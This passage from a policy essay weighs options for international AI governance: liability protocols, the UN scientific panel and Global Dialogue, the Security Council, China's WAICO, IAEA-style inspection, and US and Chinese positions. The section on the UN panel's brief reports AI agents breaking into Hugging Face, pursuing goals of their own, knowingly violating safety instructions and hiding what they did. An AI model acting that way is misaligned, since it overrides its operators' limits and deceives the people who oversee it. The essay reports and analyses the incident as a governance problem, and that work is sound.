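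Leaving liability to a later protocol is the standard compromise, but it has a poor record. Under the 1989 Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste, members were to adopt a liability protocol "as soon as practicable". They took ten years, and 25 years after that the protocol still had too few ratifications to take effect. In 1991 the states that govern Antarctica promised to write rules on liability for environmental damage there. They finished a first set in 2005, but two decades later it still lacked some of the approvals it needed. Some stand-alone liability treaties have never taken effect either.

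Postponing detailed liability rules sometimes works. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made launching states liable in a single article, and the detailed Space Liability Convention followed five years later. The negotiators had already accepted the principle, so they only had to settle how it would work. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 on genetically modified organisms only started a process for negotiating liability rules, with a target of four years. The rules took ten years to negotiate and did not take effect until 2018. They mainly require states to make operators repair damage to biodiversity, and leave compensation for victims largely to national law.

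Postponing liability may still have been right despite these failures, because some of these states probably never wanted it and would have rejected the whole treaty if it had been compulsory. For AI, that would mean losing the audits and warnings as well. But postponement also puts countries that mainly use AI at a disadvantage, because they have more bargaining power before they sign than afterwards. In the earlier example of two states, the host gained 2 a year from an agreement on prevention. The user could have refused to sign unless the host accepted up to that amount in liability. Once the host has the prevention agreement, it has no reason to accept any liability in a later protocol.

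Users could keep some of that bargaining power by giving the treaty a fixed term, since the host would have to negotiate again when it expired. But their threat to let the treaty lapse would be believable only if they were ready to do so, and a lapse would leave them worse off too. They would do better to get a small amount of liability into the first text. It could require a developer to pay the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion by its own agent, up to a low ceiling, without any finding of carelessness. That would not help the victim of an agent that nobody can identify, and compensation for larger losses would still have to wait for a protocol. But the negotiators of that protocol would start with an accepted principle, as negotiators did in space law, and would mostly argue about the amount.

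## Which international body could act, and would the major powers accept it?

A treaty that requires audits or warnings needs a body to receive them, check them and respond when a state does not comply. Several bodies could claim part of that work. The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, the Security Council has begun to discuss the most capable models, and China has founded its own AI organisation. Only the Security Council can give orders to states, and the United States and China can each veto those orders.

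### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity and publish without UN approval. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military AI, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel cannot make a company hand over its logs. Staff from the UN's digital office and two UN agencies support the panel, and the Assembly asked for that support to come from existing resources.

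The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that the three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

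Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. They also find the panel itself opaque. The first complaint is a little unfair, given what the panel wrote about cybersecurity, but it points to a real difficulty with assessments that avoid blame. Even if the panel never mentions fault, it has to choose what to emphasise. It will seem to excuse the company if it focuses on how an agent's training shaped its behaviour, and to accuse the company if it focuses on missing supervision.

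The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly UN conference open to all member states, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel released a preliminary report there and that Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a Global Fund for AI. Participants can use the Dialogue to compare national policies and build support for a treaty, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Like the panel, it relies on the UN's existing resources.

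### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Before it uses sanctions or force, it has to find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but a threat need not be anybody's fault. In 2014, for example, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It can also order provisional measures, which under Article 40 of the UN Charter are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". A government could therefore obey an order to suspend a type of AI test without conceding that it had broken any law.

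The Council has also ordered states to act against dangers that had not yet materialised. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. A similar resolution could require states to supervise developers whose AI agents have internet access.

So far the Security Council has only talked about AI. The United States convened a meeting on AI in December 2024, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair, according to the United Nations. The Council held another in September 2025, under South Korea's presidency. In December 2025, four of the fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes as Slovenia's initiative.

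France convened the next meeting on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise that has harmful uses in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

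The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The meeting was a briefing, where members make speeches rather than vote.

A Security Council vote to restrain a leading developer would probably fail. A binding resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, and a permanent member can veto enforcement measures even when they concern its own conduct. The Council could more easily act against a small state whose developers had lost control of an agent, but such action would not cover the companies that currently build the most capable models.

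### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country.

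Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to help members match supply with demand, train people, coordinate technical standards and cooperate with the UN and other bodies. None of these functions involves inspecting developers or investigating incidents.

A Council of all members will decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes could then decide a matter. Members will pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Such donations might become a problem if the organisation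 ever had to judge a donor's AI model.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation has 38 founding members and is not yet fully operational. The low threshold lets it start early, but an organisation with three members would hardly be global.

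WAICO's most immediate use is probably practical help. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training could help a country recognise an AI agent on its own servers, which few can do well today. But SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese standards. A ministry whose staff trained in China on Chinese models may find those standards the easiest to use, even without pressure to adopt them.

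### What Finland, Norway and Guterres want

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with colleagues from other countries. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, whose Prime Minister disclosed the Medicare breach two days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

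The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Agreeing to explore the idea would not commit members to creating the institution, and the text does not mention funding, voting or any power to stop a developer.

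The thresholds are the most interesting part because states would meet based on what a model can do, before it has harmed anyone and without having to establish who was responsible. But they would need a test they all trusted, and the leading developers' home governments would have to let somebody run it.

Guterres's proposal is broader and vaguer. He raised it at the General Assembly in September, two months before he set the one-year deadline in Barbados. The Express Tribune quotes him as wanting a framework that is "globally inclusive and principles-based", but he did not name a body to provide the independent oversight. The scientific panel is an obvious candidate to do the assessments, though member states would have to change its mandate before it could check compliance. Guterres also said that he would tell his successor about the importance of controlling AI. No successor had been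 chosen yet, and a new Secretary-General who needs American money and cooperation may have other priorities.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both the Finnish and Norwegian call and the agreement on China's organisation, so they evidently do not regard the two as rival camps. They could be useful intermediaries, although none of them hosts a leading frontier developer.

### How the atomic agency inspects

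People who want an international AI agency often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its members must contribute to its budget, and the United States provides about a quarter of these contributions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material.

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then compare its accounts with what they find. They measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that might reveal undeclared work. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside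 its declared facilities. The agency therefore introduced an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice in the states that accept it.

If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a serious problem, the agency's director takes it to a board of 35 member states. The board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can also report a state without proof that it is building a bomb, if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to forbidden uses. A state therefore cannot count on avoiding a report by refusing access to inspectors.

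This would be a good rule to copy for AI. If a developer had deleted the logs of a test, inspectors could report that they were unable to check it, without having to show that the test had harmed anyone. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker in other respects.

- Plutonium is hard to make, and if some is missing the accounts no longer balance. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them while the original stays in place. Chips are easier to count, but a count does not show what they are running.
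- Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%, so a measurement says a lot about a state's intentions. The same AI model can repair software or attack it.
- An inspector who learned how a developer trains its models could pass on secrets worth billions of dollars.

The biggest difference is who accepts inspection. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their weapons and allow safeguards only at civilian facilities they choose. The treaty's other members accepted full inspection, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. With AI, the United States and China most need inspecting, but they are in the position of the nuclear powers, and an agency that inspected only other states would miss most of the danger.

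The IAEA has also been slow. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, it opened almost four years later, and full inspections in most countries came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) acknowledges the slow start and the frequent deadlock among members, but favours an AI agency with treaty powers, built up through a framework convention and later protocols. Its author, the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, would have the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization monitor compliance, although the agreement that states signed in Shanghai does not give it that role.

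Inspection also depends on enforcement. The agency's inspectors warned of a problem in North Korea in the early 1990s, but neither they nor the Security Council could make the country stop its weapons programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

### Why the United States says no

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Kratsios had made a similar argument there a year earlier, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The administration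 objects to global institutions but not to all international contact, since in September 2026 it also agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents.

There is a decent case for this position. American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly, but not a foreign majority on an international board. National officials can also move faster. Washington needed only one directive to restrain Anthropic in June, whereas a new agency could spend years arguing about its budget and voting rules. Finally, if China had a seat on such a body, it might use inspections to learn how American companies train their models, or support strict rules in the hope that American courts and journalists would enforce them in the United States while Chinese breaches stayed hidden.

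The point about a rival's motives is hard to dismiss, and only reliable verification would answer it. The argument about speed is less convincing, because Washington's ability to restrain its developers quickly doesn't mean it will do so to protect people abroad. The Express Tribune reports that American technology executives agreed in September to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. Australia has no vote in American elections, and the bilateral channel would not have warned it about the Medicare portal.

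### What China supports

China supports a role for the UN, at least in principle. Its deputy foreign minister praised the new panel and Dialogue in 2025 (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*), and an envoy called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (China Daily, 2026, *Envoy*). At the Security Council in September, Ambassador Fu Cong warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing countries to take sides. He wanted every country free to choose its own AI technology and recommended open-source models, which are China's speciality.

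Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi describes China's own organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. His claim has substance, because most governments have no seat in the network of AI safety institutes, and many fear depending on American companies that could cut them off on Washington's orders. At the launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Tanzania's government, for example, could reasonably prefer a new organisation that offers it training and a vote to an older one that offers it neither. China also has its own reason to distrust the United States, because American export controls restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. It may suspect that safety rules written in the West would serve the same purpose.

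China gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN has no power over Chinese developers. Magliveras describes the Shanghai organisation as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Officials who distrust China's motives will think China wants a friendly majority to back its own standards. China could reduce that suspicion by offering inspectors access to a frontier developer, on condition that the United States did the same.

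Washington and Beijing disagree less than their speeches suggest. Washington rejects outside control of its developers, and Beijing's emphasis on national sovereignty could lead it to do the same. Russia, which also has a veto, takes a similar view. It argues that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report in Chinese.

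Britain and France want more international governance. At the same meeting, France's foreign minister called for rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China and can meet quickly, but it has no inspectors and its decisions are not legally binding.

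### One agency or several?

In a 2020 paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found that a central body could have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. They also warned that it could be slow and brittle, and that a badly designed one might be worse than having several bodies.

Several existing bodies can start sooner than a new agency. The scientific panel published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when a new agency would not yet have had a headquarters. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) similarly recommends cooperation in specific areas, because governments can show practical results without first agreeing on broad principles. In an emergency, though, an established agency with staff on call would probably be faster than five organisations that first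 had to work out who was in charge.

A central agency should also cover more, since it could follow a model from its developer in one country to its victims in another, but only if the leading AI powers join. An agency with strict inspections and no American or Chinese members would cover less of frontier AI than a weak network plus a bilateral channel. A UN agency would seem legitimate to more governments than a Western network or an organisation based in Shanghai, but it might lose that support if it applied its rules only to countries without a Security Council veto.

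The main danger with several bodies is that each leaves a problem to the others. Suppose a single agency would respond to a serious warning 60% of the time. If three independent bodies each responded at that rate, at least one would respond in about 94% of cases. But if each relied on the others and responded only 20% of the time, at least one would respond in only 49%. Three bodies do worse than the single agency if each responds less than about 26% of the time. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance which of them should respond first, as bank supervisors eventually did with foreign branches.

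This table shows what each body could do about a dangerous model or agent before anyone has decided who was responsible. For bodies that do not exist yet, the entries are based on their supporters' proposals.

| Body | Assess | Convene states | Verify | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes, from evidence that others provide | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No, but it can discuss the panel's findings | Yes, once a year | No | No |
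| Security Council | Yes, with outside experts | Yes, at short notice | Yes, by sending inspectors | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it |
| China's organisation | Possibly, through joint research | Yes, its own members | No stated power | No |
| Institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call | Yes, against its own standards | Yes, when a model crosses a threshold | It would "enable" this | Not proposed |
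| Guterres's framework | Yes, through shared tests | Not specified | Through independent oversight | Not proposed |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Yes | Yes, through its board | Yes, where states accept inspection | No, but it could report to the Security Council |

The major powers cannot easily prevent assessments or meetings. The General Assembly can appoint experts by majority, so the panel started work despite the American vote against it. No state can veto a conference either. However, the United States can limit what the panel learns by discouraging American companies from cooperating.

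Verification needs consent from the states that host the developers. The most plausible start would be a small reciprocal arrangement in which American and Chinese inspectors, or neutral ones, checked a few agreed facts, such as whether a company had kept its test logs. Neither government has publicly offered such an arrangement.

An order to halt is harder still because the Security Council gives orders to states, so even a resolution that avoided a veto would rely on the host government to stop the company. For now, if an American developer's agent were spreading through foreign networks, the affected governments could call a Council meeting and publish what they knew, but only the company or the US government could order the agent shut down.
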